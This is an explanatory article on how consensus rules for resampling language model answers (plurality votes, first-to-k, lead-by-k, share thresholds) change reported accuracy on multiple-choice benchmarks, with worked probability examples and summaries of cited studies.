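# Resampling language model answers until one option dominates: how consensus rules change reported accuracy

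## What does it mean to resample a model until one option dominates?

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Evaluators often test them on multiple-choice benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with lettered options and an answer key. The score is the share of questions on which the model's option matches the key. However, a model often gives different answers to the same question, such as A the first time and C the second. Some evaluators therefore ask each question several times and record whichever option comes to dominate. The full procedure for turning several answers into one recorded answer is called a *consensus rule*. Many such rules exist, and a model can get a question right under one rule and wrong under another.

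A *draw* is a single answer sampled from the model with no earlier attempts in its context. How much draws differ depends heavily on the model. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) put benchmark questions in general knowledge and medicine to 26 openly available models, ten times each. Even with the randomness set low, the small models typically gave the same option at least nine times out of ten on only 50% to 80% of the questions. Larger models were much more consistent. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), agreement across three runs ranged from 92.30% to 100%, depending on the model. Accuracy can stay nearly constant even when individual answers change. One model in that comparison, JEV, changed its option at least once on 24 of 1,273 questions, but its accuracy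 only moved between 87.98% and 88.30%.

### Why repeated answers differ

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software running the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*, or pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*. With sampling, two runs can diverge at any step.

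How random the sampling is depends on a setting called *temperature*. If z_i is the raw score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one flattens them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

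| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 78.2 points |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 43.5 points |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 19.8 points |

Temperature changes how concentrated the probabilities are but never their ranking. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually treats that setting as a request for greedy decoding. Greedy decoding still does not guarantee identical answers from a commercial service. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the mix of requests a server processes together, low-level numerical details and unannounced changes of model version can all shift the probabilities slightly before sampling.

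Suppose the four tokens were the letters A to D, and the model replied with only a letter. Each row of the table would then be the model's *answer distribution* for that question, meaning the probability that it gives each option under fixed settings. The most probable option is the *modal answer* (A in every row), and the gap in probability between the top two options is the *margin*. The models that Pinhanez and colleagues tested had to put the letter first, so temperature affected it almost directly. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 tuned to follow instructions, the share of general-knowledge questions with at least nine matching answers out of ten fell from 79% at temperature 0.3 to 62% at 0.7 and 50% at 1.0.

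Things are less tidy when the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, a practice known as *chain of thought*. Randomness then enters at every token of the reasoning, and one different word early on can lead to a different calculation and a different letter. The probability of option A becomes the combined probability of every possible piece of reasoning that ends in A. Nobody can read that number off a single step. The practical way to learn it is to draw repeatedly and count. (Greedy decoding follows just one of those lines of reasoning, and it need not end in the modal answer.)

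Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, compare resampling a model to drawing coloured balls from a bag one at a time, putting each back after noting its colour. The task is to name the most common colour in the bag. How hard this is depends mostly on the margin: a bag with 64 red balls and 20 blue ones in a hundred takes few draws, while one with 41 red and 39 blue may need thousands. With enough draws, the observed shares approach the true ones, by the law of large numbers, and the option drawn most often will be the model's modal answer. That answer may still be wrong, and Liu and colleagues note that their procedure will then identify it with the same confidence as a right one.

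### The family of rules

The simplest consensus rule is the *plurality vote*. The evaluator fixes the number of draws in advance and records the most frequent option. Most papers call this a majority vote, although the winner may have less than half the votes. With four options and seven draws, for example, three votes are enough to win if the other options get two, one and one.

Under the remaining rules, the answers so far affect what happens next. A *first-to-k rule* has the evaluator keep drawing until some option has k votes. The process always ends, provided the answers are readable. With four options, eight draws can give every option two votes, so a first-to-three rule must finish by the ninth draw. *EMS* (2026) describes a similar rule in which several AI agents vote in turn and voting stops once the remaining votes could not change the leader. With seven available votes and only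 two options, this is equivalent to first-to-four.

Under a *lead-by-k rule*, the evaluator keeps sampling until one option is k votes ahead of every other, whatever its total. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, under the name "first-to-ahead-by-k". The rule doesn't limit the number of samples, so sampling can continue indefinitely if the top two options stay fewer than k votes apart.

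With a *share threshold*, the evaluator accepts the leading option only if it makes up at least a set fraction of the draws. Pinhanez and colleagues repeated each question ten times and labelled it "SURE" if nine or ten answers agreed and "UNSURE" otherwise, so a lead of eight to two was not enough.

Another rule stops at a *run of identical answers*. In *Escape Sky-high Cost*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) draw answers in separate blocks and stop as soon as all the answers in a block agree. The blocks contain five answers for most tasks and eight for the hardest. If no block agrees within the limit of 40 or 64 draws, they take the most common answer across all draws. A run of identical answers that straddles two blocks does not trigger the stop.

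Other *stopping rules* (the part of a consensus rule that decides whether to draw again) use a statistical estimate instead of a count. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule that stops when the estimated probability that the current leader is really ahead passes 95%. After ten draws, that estimate is much higher for a split of 8, 1 and 1 than for a split of 4, 4 and 2.

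### Eight draws, several answers

Take a question on which the model's successive draws come out B, A, A, B, B, A, A, A. The running totals are:

| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | B | A | A | B | B | A | A | A |
| Votes for A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Votes for B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An evaluator who draws once records B. First-to-two gives A at draw 3. First-to-three gives B at draw 5, because B gets its third vote one draw before A does. A plurality of seven draws gives A by four votes to three. Lead-by-two also gives A, but only at draw 8, when either option first leads by two votes.

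The same model can pass or fail this question depending on the rule. If the right answer is A, it fails under the single draw and first-to-three and passes under the others. If the right answer is B, the results are reversed.

Small changes to the rule can also change the result. A plurality vote over the first five draws would have recorded B. After eight draws, A has 62.5% of the answers, which meets a 60% threshold but not a 75% one. The first run of three identical answers is at draws 6 to 8, so a rule that accepts any run of three would stop there with A. If the three answers had to fall in the same separate block of three, sampling would continue, because draws 1 to 3 and 4 to 6 are both mixed.

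In this example, the recorded answer depends heavily on the order of the draws. If the same eight answers had arrived as five As followed by three Bs, all five rules in the first paragraph after the table would have recorded A. A plurality vote over all eight draws depends only on the final counts, but when an evaluator stops early, the result also depends on which answers came first. The example is deliberately awkward, and the choice of rule hardly matters on a question where the model gives A 99% of the time.

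### What else a rule has to settle

An evaluator using a "first to three" rule also has to decide when to give up, how to handle ties, how to treat unreadable answers, and what to record if no option qualifies.

The evaluator decides when to give up by setting a cap on the number of draws. With a cap of seven, a lead-by-two rule would have ended the example above without a winner. The evaluator then needs a *fallback*, the result recorded when no option meets the rule. Li and colleagues fall back on the plurality of all draws, whereas Liu and colleagues allow an explicit refusal to answer. The choice of fallback affects *coverage*, the share of questions for which the rule records an answer.

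Methods for breaking ties vary. The evaluation in *RoiRL* (2025) breaks them at random, so recounting the same draws can change the result. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, rank the options beforehand and always resolve ties in the same direction.

An answer is unreadable if it fits none of the options, for instance because the model rambled until it hit the length limit. Meyerson and colleagues discard badly formed responses and draw again, because they think a formatting error may be a symptom of faulty reasoning. In Li and Li's experiments, an unreadable answer uses up one of the allotted draws without adding a vote. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, count it as a vote for "no answer", which can win.

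That last paper is a good example of a fully specified rule. On 200 radiology questions, Wind and colleagues took 20 draws per question from most models and as few as three from the most expensive. If "no answer" led or tied for the lead, they scored the question as wrong. If two real options tied, they took the alphabetically first. Suppose ten draws produce four As, two Bs and four unreadable answers. They would score the question as wrong even if A were correct, whereas a rule that counted unreadable answers as draws but not as votes would select A by four votes to two.

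### Improving a model or measuring it

Voting over repeated samples began as a way to get better answers. The standard practice had been to have the model reason step by step under greedy decoding. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead sampled 40 reasoning paths per question and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They called this method *self-consistency*. They hypothesized that a problem often has several valid routes to its one right answer, while mistaken routes lead to different wrong answers. Accuracy for Google's PaLM model rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

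In that use, the vote is part of the system under test. The 74.4% is the accuracy of PaLM with a vote over 40 sampled answers, and someone who asks PaLM once should not expect it. Meyerson and colleagues split a puzzle of more than a million moves into single moves, voted on each one and completed the whole sequence without an error. That result doesn't measure how reliable the underlying model is on its own.

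An evaluator may instead want to find out what a model answers. The vote then filters out the luck of a single draw to identify the answer the model gives most often, whether right or wrong. A voting system should be accurate for the compute it uses, whereas a measurement should give the same result when repeated and describe the model that people actually use. A rule that raised the score by twenty points could therefore be a poor way to measure the model. The two aims can also lead to different designs within one study. Wind and colleagues measured accuracy in their main experiment from one greedy answer per question and used the repeated draws to measure how stable the answers were.

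Neither use should be confused with *pass@k*, another score that relies on repeated draws. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k draws is correct. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave it its standard estimator, for programs that either pass a set of tests or fail. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) sets it out, the evaluator takes n draws, counts the c correct ones and computes

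pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of n; the benchmark score is the average over questions. In the eight-draw example, suppose B is right. There are 28 possible pairs of draws and 10 of them contain only As, so pass@2 is 18/28, or 64%. By the same formula pass@5 is 98%. A plurality of the eight draws gets the question wrong.

Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds can be reasonable for programs, since a developer with a good set of tests can try five candidates and keep the one that works. Multiple-choice questions have no such check except the answer key. Someone guessing at random among four options would reach a pass@8 of 90%, because the chance of missing all eight times is only 0.75 to the eighth power. The same guesser would score 25% under a plurality vote with random tie-breaking.

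The two scores also diverge on real models. Li and Li analysed a public collection of 10,000 answers per problem from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. As the number of draws rose from 16 to 1,024, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 80.0% to 95.2%. The accuracy of the plurality vote stayed near 60%, because the model gave the additional correct answers too rarely for them to win.

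## What does majority voting do to a benchmark score?

Majority voting can raise a benchmark score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how often the model answers each question correctly and whether its wrong answers are concentrated on one option. Questions with two options are the simplest case, because every wrong answer is the same.

### One question with two options

Let q be the probability that a single draw is correct. A vote over three draws is correct if all three draws are right, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are. The one wrong draw can come first, second or last, so the probability of exactly two right draws is 3q²(1 − q). Adding these gives

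P₃ = q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³

If q is 0.6, three votes are correct 64.8% of the time. If q is 0.3, they are correct only 21.6% of the time, and at exactly 0.5 the vote changes nothing. For any odd number of draws m, the formula adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes in which more than half the draws are right:

P_m = Σ C(m, j) q^j (1 − q)^(m−j), over every j greater than m/2

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives a useful expression for the effect of two extra votes. Going from 2n + 1 draws to 2n + 3 changes the probability of a correct result by

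C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]^(n+1) × (2q − 1)

Two new votes can overturn a result only if one option leads by a single vote and both new votes go to the other. The last factor is positive when q is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. More votes therefore keep pushing a question the same way, towards a probability of 1 above 0.5 and towards 0 below it. The factor q(1 − q) is largest near 0.5, which is why close questions keep moving long after the lopsided ones have settled. (A fourth vote adds nothing here. If the evaluator breaks ties at random, four votes are exactly as accurate as three, and six are as accurate as five.)

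### From one question to a hundred

The expected benchmark score under majority voting is the probability that the vote picks the correct answer, averaged over the questions. Plotting this score against the number of votes gives the *vote-accuracy curve*, which starts at the accuracy of a single sampled answer.

Take a benchmark of 100 two-option questions. Suppose that the model has q = 0.9 on 50 of them, q = 0.6 on 30 and q = 0.3 on the last 20. One draw per question gives an expected score of 45 + 18 + 6 = 69%. The rest follows from the formula:

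| Votes per question | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 21 | 101 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, q = 0.9 | 90.0% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 questions, q = 0.6 | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 82.6% | 97.9% | 100% |
| 20 questions, q = 0.3 | 30.0% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0% |
| **Benchmark score** | 69.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 75.3% | 79.4% | 80% |

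With unlimited votes, the score is the share of questions whose most common answer is right. Here that is 80%, a net gain of 11 points over a single draw. Voting adds 5 points on the questions with q = 0.9 and 12 on those with q = 0.6, but it loses the 6 points the model got from sometimes answering the hard questions correctly.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the *modal ceiling*. They find that the vote settles within a few dozen draws, after which extra samples only reinforce confident mistakes. How soon the vote settles depends on the benchmark. In the example above, the 30 fairly close questions are still changing the score after 21 votes, and a benchmark with many questions near q = 0.5 would take far longer to settle.

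### Curves that change direction

The score rises at every step in the example, but more draws can also lower it. In *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that vote accuracy often rose and then fell as they added draws. This happened with GPT-3.5 on the physics questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. When they separated the questions by difficulty, more draws raised accuracy on the easy ones and lowered it on the hard ones. They argued that a mix of easy and hard questions could explain why overall accuracy rose and then fell.

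Liu has since worked out every shape that the curve can take on two-option questions. Five of Liu's examples start from the same single-draw accuracy of 75%. The table gives their make-up and limits, with the five-vote scores worked out from the formula above:

| Shape of the curve | Questions in the benchmark | 1 vote | 5 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 75% with q = 1, 25% with q = 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
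| Falls | 67% with q = 1, 33% with q = 0.25 | 75% | 70.1% | 66.7% |
| Dips, then rises | 58% with q = 1, 21% with q = 0.6, 21% with q = 0.2 | 75% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| Rises, then falls | 70% with q = 0.9, 30% with q = 0.4 | 75% | 78.9% | 70% |
| Rises slowly | 49% with q = 1, 51% with q = 0.51 | 75% | 75.4% | 100% |

On the benchmark whose score rises and then falls, three votes raise accuracy by 7.2 points on the easy questions (q = 0.9) and lower it by 4.8 points on the hard ones (q = 0.4). The score goes up because the gain is larger than the loss and there are more easy questions. After five votes, accuracy on the easy questions can rise by less than one more point, while accuracy on the hard ones is still 32% and can fall toward zero. The score therefore falls from seven votes on.

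Voting raises the score on this benchmark by four points with five votes but lowers it by five points with several hundred, so whether an evaluator finds that voting helps depends on how many votes they use. The slowly rising score reaches only about 79% with 101 votes, and an evaluator couldn't tell from that result that its limit is 100%. Liu also constructs a mixture of questions whose curve changes direction infinitely often, although its rises and falls total at most 50 points.

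So neither the single-draw accuracy nor an early gain settles what more votes will do. (In a companion paper, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), Liu derives bounds on later points of the curve from two runs per question.)

### Why four options are different

If a model gives the right answer to a four-option question 40% of the time, the effect of majority voting depends on how its wrong answers are distributed. If it picks each of the three wrong options 20% of the time, the right answer is the most common one, and a vote over unlimited draws will always select it. If it picks a single wrong option the other 60% of the time, as it must when there are only two options, a vote over unlimited draws will never select the right answer. With three draws and ties broken at random, the vote is correct 44.8% of the time in the first case and 35.2%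 in the second, compared with 40% for a single draw in both.

For any number of options, if the model picks the right one more than 50% of the time, it always wins the vote with enough samples. On a four-option question, a right option picked less than 25% of the time always loses, since some other option must be ahead of it. Between 25% and 50%, the result depends on how the model spreads its errors across the wrong options. q alone no longer determines the result, so Liu's classification of the curves doesn't carry over.

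Li and Li calculated how large this effect can get. They took a model that gives the right answer 30% of the time, an unreadable one 10% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. They then divided the 60% equally among more and more different wrong answers and computed the accuracy of a plurality vote over 16 draws, with the right answer losing every tie:

| Different wrong answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
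|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a 16-draw vote | 7.4% | 27.7% | 53.0% | 71.9% | 83.0% | 88.7% |

A single draw is right 30% of the time in every column. When there is only one wrong answer, it comes up twice as often as the right one, but when there are 32, each comes up less than 2% of the time. This is an exact calculation for an invented model. No ordinary multiple-choice question has 32 wrong options, but much of the effect appears with just four. Li and Li also prove that, in general, merging several wrong answers into one can never improve a plurality vote.

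Li and Li saw something similar in a real model. In their Word16 task, a model has to sort 16 words, which they shuffled before each draw to make the model less likely to repeat the same mistake. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, shuffling raised the accuracy of a 16-draw vote from 57.4% to 78.5%, while single-draw accuracy changed by no more than a quarter of a point. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test related to MMLU, the same method seemed to add 6 points on an initial set of questions but only 0.3 on 768 others, a gain indistinguishable from zero. This may be because a model on a multiple-choice test tends to choose the same plausible wrong option however the question is laid out, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

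Two models with the same single-draw accuracy can have very different vote accuracies if one keeps giving the same wrong answer and the other gives a variety of wrong answers. Voting could even reverse the ranking of two models. On Word16, the 4-billion-parameter model was 12 points more accurate than the 2-billion-parameter model from the same family on single draws, but 8 points less accurate under a vote. The 8-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.105), so this result suggests a reversal but doesn't demonstrate one.

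### Most questions get worse and the score goes up

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, looked at the effect of voting question by question. The test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics with four options each. Bahuguna took 64 draws per question from two small models at temperature 0.7, and compared the expected accuracy of one draw with that of a 64-draw vote:

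| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with one draw | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Score with a 64-draw vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Majority voting can raise a benchmark score while lowering accuracy on most questions, because the score depends on the sizes of the gains and losses as well as on how many there are. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on 60 questions, where one wrong option dominates, and 65% of the time on another 40. Its single-draw score is 38%. With unlimited votes, accuracy falls by 20 points to zero on the 60 questions and rises by 35 points to 100% on the other 40, so the score rises to 40%.

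The largest gains in the table also show wrong answers splitting across options. Llama gained 70 points on a question it got right in only 30% of its draws. The correct answer still won because the other 70% was divided among three options. Llama lost 46 points on a question it got right in 46% of its draws, because one wrong option came up more often.

The headline percentages need careful interpretation, though, because the criterion for harm is easy to meet. Llama had 64 draws per question, and the 64-draw vote used every readable one, so each question had a single vote result, right or wrong. A question therefore counts as harmed whenever a wrong option won and at least one draw was right. The vote was wrong on 136 of the 198 questions, and 130 of those count as harmed. Qwen's results are similar, so the finding is nearly equivalent to these models' most common answer being wrong on most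 GPQA questions.

Some of those verdicts also depend on chance. When four options are nearly tied, another 64 draws could easily put a different option ahead and move the question from harmed to helped. On one question, Bahuguna estimated Qwen's 64-vote accuracy at 99.3% or 70.5%, depending on whether each draw was returned to the pool before the next. Chance matters most for Llama, whose single-draw score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

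To avoid reading too much into the data, Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 of the questions and fixed them before testing them on the other 151. On those 151, voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% of questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Qwen scored 31.8% on them with or without the vote, so its overall gain came from the 47 questions used for exploration, which were easier. Over all 198 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the share of questions on which voting lowered Qwen's accuracy runs from 49.5% to 63.6%, which only just includes values below half.

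### Agreement as a guide to when to vote

If voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, an evaluator would want to tell them apart without the answer key. Using the key to choose the best number of votes for each question would have raised scores substantially, to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, although Bahuguna estimates that several points of the improvement come from choosing and scoring on the same draws.

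Bahuguna tested a gate that takes eight draws and accepts the leading option if at least six of them agree. Otherwise, it goes on to a 64-draw vote. The gate scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, slightly below the 36.9% and 31.3% from using the 64-draw vote on every question. It used fewer draws, about 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama. None of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried, with four or eight initial draws and various thresholds, beat the plain vote by a meaningful margin.

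Agreement turned out to say little about whether an answer was right:

| Share of draws for the leading option | Qwen: leading option correct | Llama: leading option correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 questions |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% of 83 questions | 33.3% of 84 questions |
| 75% or more | 52.5% of 59 questions | 28.6% of 35 questions |

Even when Qwen gave the same option at least three times out of four, that option was wrong nearly half the time. For Llama, strong agreement made no visible difference to accuracy. Its highest-agreement group did slightly worse than its lowest-agreement group, but by less than one question. Bahuguna does not explain why the gate failed and calls it an open problem.

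Part of the failure seems to follow from the gate's design. If six of eight draws agree on a wrong option, a vote over 64 draws will probably pick that option too, so the gate's choice hardly matters. To recover the losses, a gate would have to identify questions with a wrong favourite and handle them without a vote, for example by keeping a single draw. It can't use agreement to identify them if wrong favourites are as popular as right ones. It remains unexplained why wrong favourites are so popular in these models.

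These are small models on a test that is very hard for them. With stronger models, the most common answer is wrong on far fewer questions, but this still happens. Bahuguna cites a study in which Zhang and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models answered correctly about nine times in ten. For 60% of the errors, the model gave consistent answers at least 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reworded the questions instead of resampling the answers, so their study is only a rough parallel.

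### Results across more models

On most benchmarks, voting gives a modest gain. In *SafeLawBench*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models 24,860 multiple-choice questions about law and safety. They took five answers per question, at a temperature 0.1 above each model's default, and recorded the most frequent one. The average score improved for 18 of the 20 models. The score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which almost never changed its answer, barely moved.

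Voting had opposite effects on the two weakest models. Vicuna-7B, which was right in 43% of its draws, gained more than any other model, while Vicuna-13B, which was right in 31%, lost 0.6 points. A gain at 43% would be surprising if every question had a single strong wrong option, but it fits a model whose errors are scattered. Cao and colleagues' own explanation is that voting helps most when a model is fairly accurate but inconsistent.

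The measured gain also depends on which single-answer score the vote is compared with. Cao and colleagues report that voting improved Llama-3.1-70B's score by 2.4 points, to 76.6%. The model's single answers at its default temperature had scored 75.2%, so the gain over those was 1.4 points. The smaller figure is the relevant one for anyone deciding whether to replace ordinary single answers from this model with a vote.

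In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied a task with two options. A language model judges whether a report or a record of coding work produced by another AI meets a stated requirement. Human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. Six judge models each gave nine verdicts on every item in a fifth of the benchmark. On the coding items, five of the judges scored between 0.6 and 4.0 points higher with nine votes than with one. The sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, gained 0.6 points with three votes, returned to its single-vote score with five, and fell 3.6 points below it with nine.

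To explain the decline, Peng and colleagues estimated q for each item as the share of its nine verdicts that were right. On the 19.8% of items where the estimate was below 0.5, the judge's accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five, 2.4% with seven and 0.0% with nine. Part of this pattern is automatic, so its match with the formula at the start of this section is not a proper test of the explanation. The same nine verdicts determined both the grouping and the nine-vote result. An item enters the low group only if at most four of its nine verdicts are right, so the majority must be wrong. The nine-vote figure would be 0.0% even if the judge had tossed a coin for each verdict. A proper test would estimate q from some runs and hold the vote with others.

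The judge's overall score dropped by 3.6 points, and this drop doesn't depend on the grouping. It was measured on only about 170 items, but it is large compared with the variation between this judge's single runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

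## How does the rule for stopping change the recorded answer?

As the eight-draw example showed, the stopping rule can change which option wins. It also changes how strong the winner's support looks when sampling ends, sometimes greatly.

Suppose a question has two options. In each independent draw, the model gives A, the more likely option, with probability p, and B with probability q = 1 − p. A may be right or wrong, so q is no longer the chance of a correct answer, as it was in the majority voting formulas.

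### First-to-k gives the same answer as a fixed vote

With two options, a first-to-k rule records the same answer as a majority vote over 2k − 1 draws. For example, five draws always give one option at least three votes, so a first-to-three rule stops by the fifth draw. If the evaluator continued to five draws after one option reached three votes, the other could finish with at most two, so the winner would not change.

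The majority-vote formula therefore applies directly. The benefit of stopping early is fewer draws. If p is 0.6, first-to-two needs 2.48 draws on average instead of three, and first-to-three needs 4.07 instead of five.

With more than two options, the rules can disagree. If the draws are B, C, B, A, B, A, A, A, A, first-to-three stops at the fifth draw and records B, but a plurality vote over all nine draws records A by five votes to three.

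### Lead-by-k multiplies the odds

Under lead-by-two, one possible run is A, B, A, A, which A wins by three votes to one. Its probability is p³q. Swapping every letter gives B, A, B, B, a win for B with probability pq³. The run that A wins is (p/q)² times as probable as its mirror image. Every winning run for A has a mirror image, and under lead-by-k the ratio is always (p/q)^k, because the winner always finishes exactly k votes ahead. A's odds of winning are therefore (p/q)^k, which as a probability is

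P(A wins) = p^k / (p^k + q^k)

This is a version of the *gambler's ruin problem*. Two players start with k coins each. In every round, one coin changes hands, and the first player wins it with probability p. They play until one has no coins left. The first player's net winnings correspond to A's lead, and Meyerson and colleagues derive the formula from the game's known solution.

If p is 0.6, the odds on a single draw are 1.5 to 1. Stopping at a lead of two squares the odds to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69.2%, and stopping at a lead of three cubes them to 3.375 to 1, or 77.1%.

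The average number of draws equals A's average final lead divided by the average change in that lead per draw. Each draw adds p − q, or 0.2 votes, to A's lead on average. Lead-by-two ends with A two votes ahead 69.2% of the time and two behind 30.8% of the time, so A's average final lead is 0.77 votes. Dividing by 0.2 gives an average of 3.85 draws. The same calculation gives 8.14 draws for lead-by-three.

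When the model is reliable, the odds of recording the right answer grow quickly with the required lead. If p is 0.9, lead-by-eight picks the wrong option about once in 43 million questions and needs only ten draws on average. Over a million such steps, the chance of any error would be about 2%. This is why Meyerson and colleagues could expect a model to complete a million-move puzzle by voting, as long as the right move is the more likely one at every step.

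Unreadable answers don't affect the formula if the evaluator discards them. *Genome-Wide Epigenetic Modifications as a Shared Memory Consensus Problem* (2020) uses a version of the gambler's ruin in which some rounds change nothing. These rounds lengthen the game but don't affect each player's chance of winning. If a model gives A 48% of the time, B 32% and an unreadable answer 20%, lead-by-two still records A 69.2% of the time, but it takes 4.81 draws on average. A third option that can win is harder to handle. Meyerson and colleagues know of no closed formula for that case, so they assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers go to one rival.

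The table compares the rules on a question with p = 0.6 and on the earlier benchmark of 100 two-option questions, where the model's chance of being right is 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on the question.

| Rule | A recorded, p = 0.6 | Average draws, p = 0.6 | Benchmark score | Average draws per benchmark question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 60.0% | 1 | 69.0% | 1 |
| First-to-two | 64.8% | 2.48 | 72.4% | 2.32 |
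| First-to-three | 68.3% | 4.07 | 73.3% | 3.66 |
| First-to-five | 73.3% | 7.35 | 73.9% | 6.35 |
| Lead-by-two | 69.2% | 3.85 | 73.3% | 3.06 |
| Lead-by-three | 77.1% | 8.14 | 74.5% | 5.59 |

Lead-by-two matches the benchmark score of first-to-three, and lead-by-three scores higher than first-to-five, both with fewer draws. Lead-by-k rules are efficient because they use more of their draws on questions where the leading answers are close in probability. Lead-by-three averages 3.7 draws on questions where the more likely answer has a 0.9 probability per draw and 8.1 where that probability is 0.6, whereas first-to-five averages 5.6 and 7.4.

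Stopping at a fixed lead is an example of the *sequential probability ratio test*. Armitage describes this test, which Abraham Wald developed for testing military equipment in the Second World War, in the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*. After each observation, the test compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, and it stops once the ratio is large enough in favor of either one. If the hypotheses are "A has 60%" and "B has 60%", the ratio is 1.5 raised to the power of A's lead, so stopping at a fixed ratio is the same as stopping at a fixed lead. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when one of the two hypotheses is true.

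The price is an occasional long run. Even lead-by-two, at p = 0.6, needs more than ten draws in 2.5% of runs.

### A share threshold can be empty

Suppose a rule stops sampling when one option has at least 60% of the draws, after a minimum of three draws. With two options, three draws can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so the leader always has at least two thirds. Sampling therefore always stops at the third draw, and the 60% requirement has no effect. Without a minimum, sampling would always stop after one draw, because the leading option would have 100% of the draws and pass any threshold. The recorded "consensus" would then be a single answer.

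*On Unbiased Estimation for the Group Testing Problem* (Haber, Malinovsky and Albert, 2016) describes sampling rules by their boundaries, following work by Girshick, Mosteller and Savage from 1946. On a grid with votes for A on the horizontal axis and votes for B on the vertical axis, each draw extends a path one step right or up. Sampling ends when the path reaches the boundary.

The boundary for lead-by-k is a pair of parallel diagonal lines, each k votes away from a tie. With a share threshold, the two lines instead spread out from the corner where every path begins. Near that corner they are so close together that almost any path hits one of them, but the lead an option needs grows with the number of draws. Under a 60% threshold, an option needs a lead of one vote after five draws and 20 votes after 100.

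A strict threshold tends to stop a run early or not at all. If an evaluator requires 80% agreement and checks from the fifth draw onwards, then with p = 0.6, sampling stops at the fifth draw in 42% of runs and later in only about 4%. The other 53% or so never reach the threshold, so their recorded result depends on the fallback.

### Why a good start counts for so much

Early checks favour whichever option starts well, because a lucky start can end the sampling before the other option has had time to catch up. With p = 0.6, the first draw is B 40% of the time. The table shows how much that one draw matters:

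| Rule | A's chance of winning if the first draw is A | If the first draw is B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-by-two | 87.7% | 41.5% | 46 points |
| First-to-three | 82.1% | 47.5% | 35 points |
| Vote over 21 draws | 87.2% | 75.5% | 12 points |

This doesn't favour B as such. A is the likelier option, so it gets the lucky start more often. But the more a rule depends on the first few draws, the closer its result is to that of a single draw, and the more likely it is to change if the evaluator runs the test again. (First-to-three has the same first-draw gap as a full vote over five draws, since the two always agree. Its result depends heavily on the first draw because five draws are few.)

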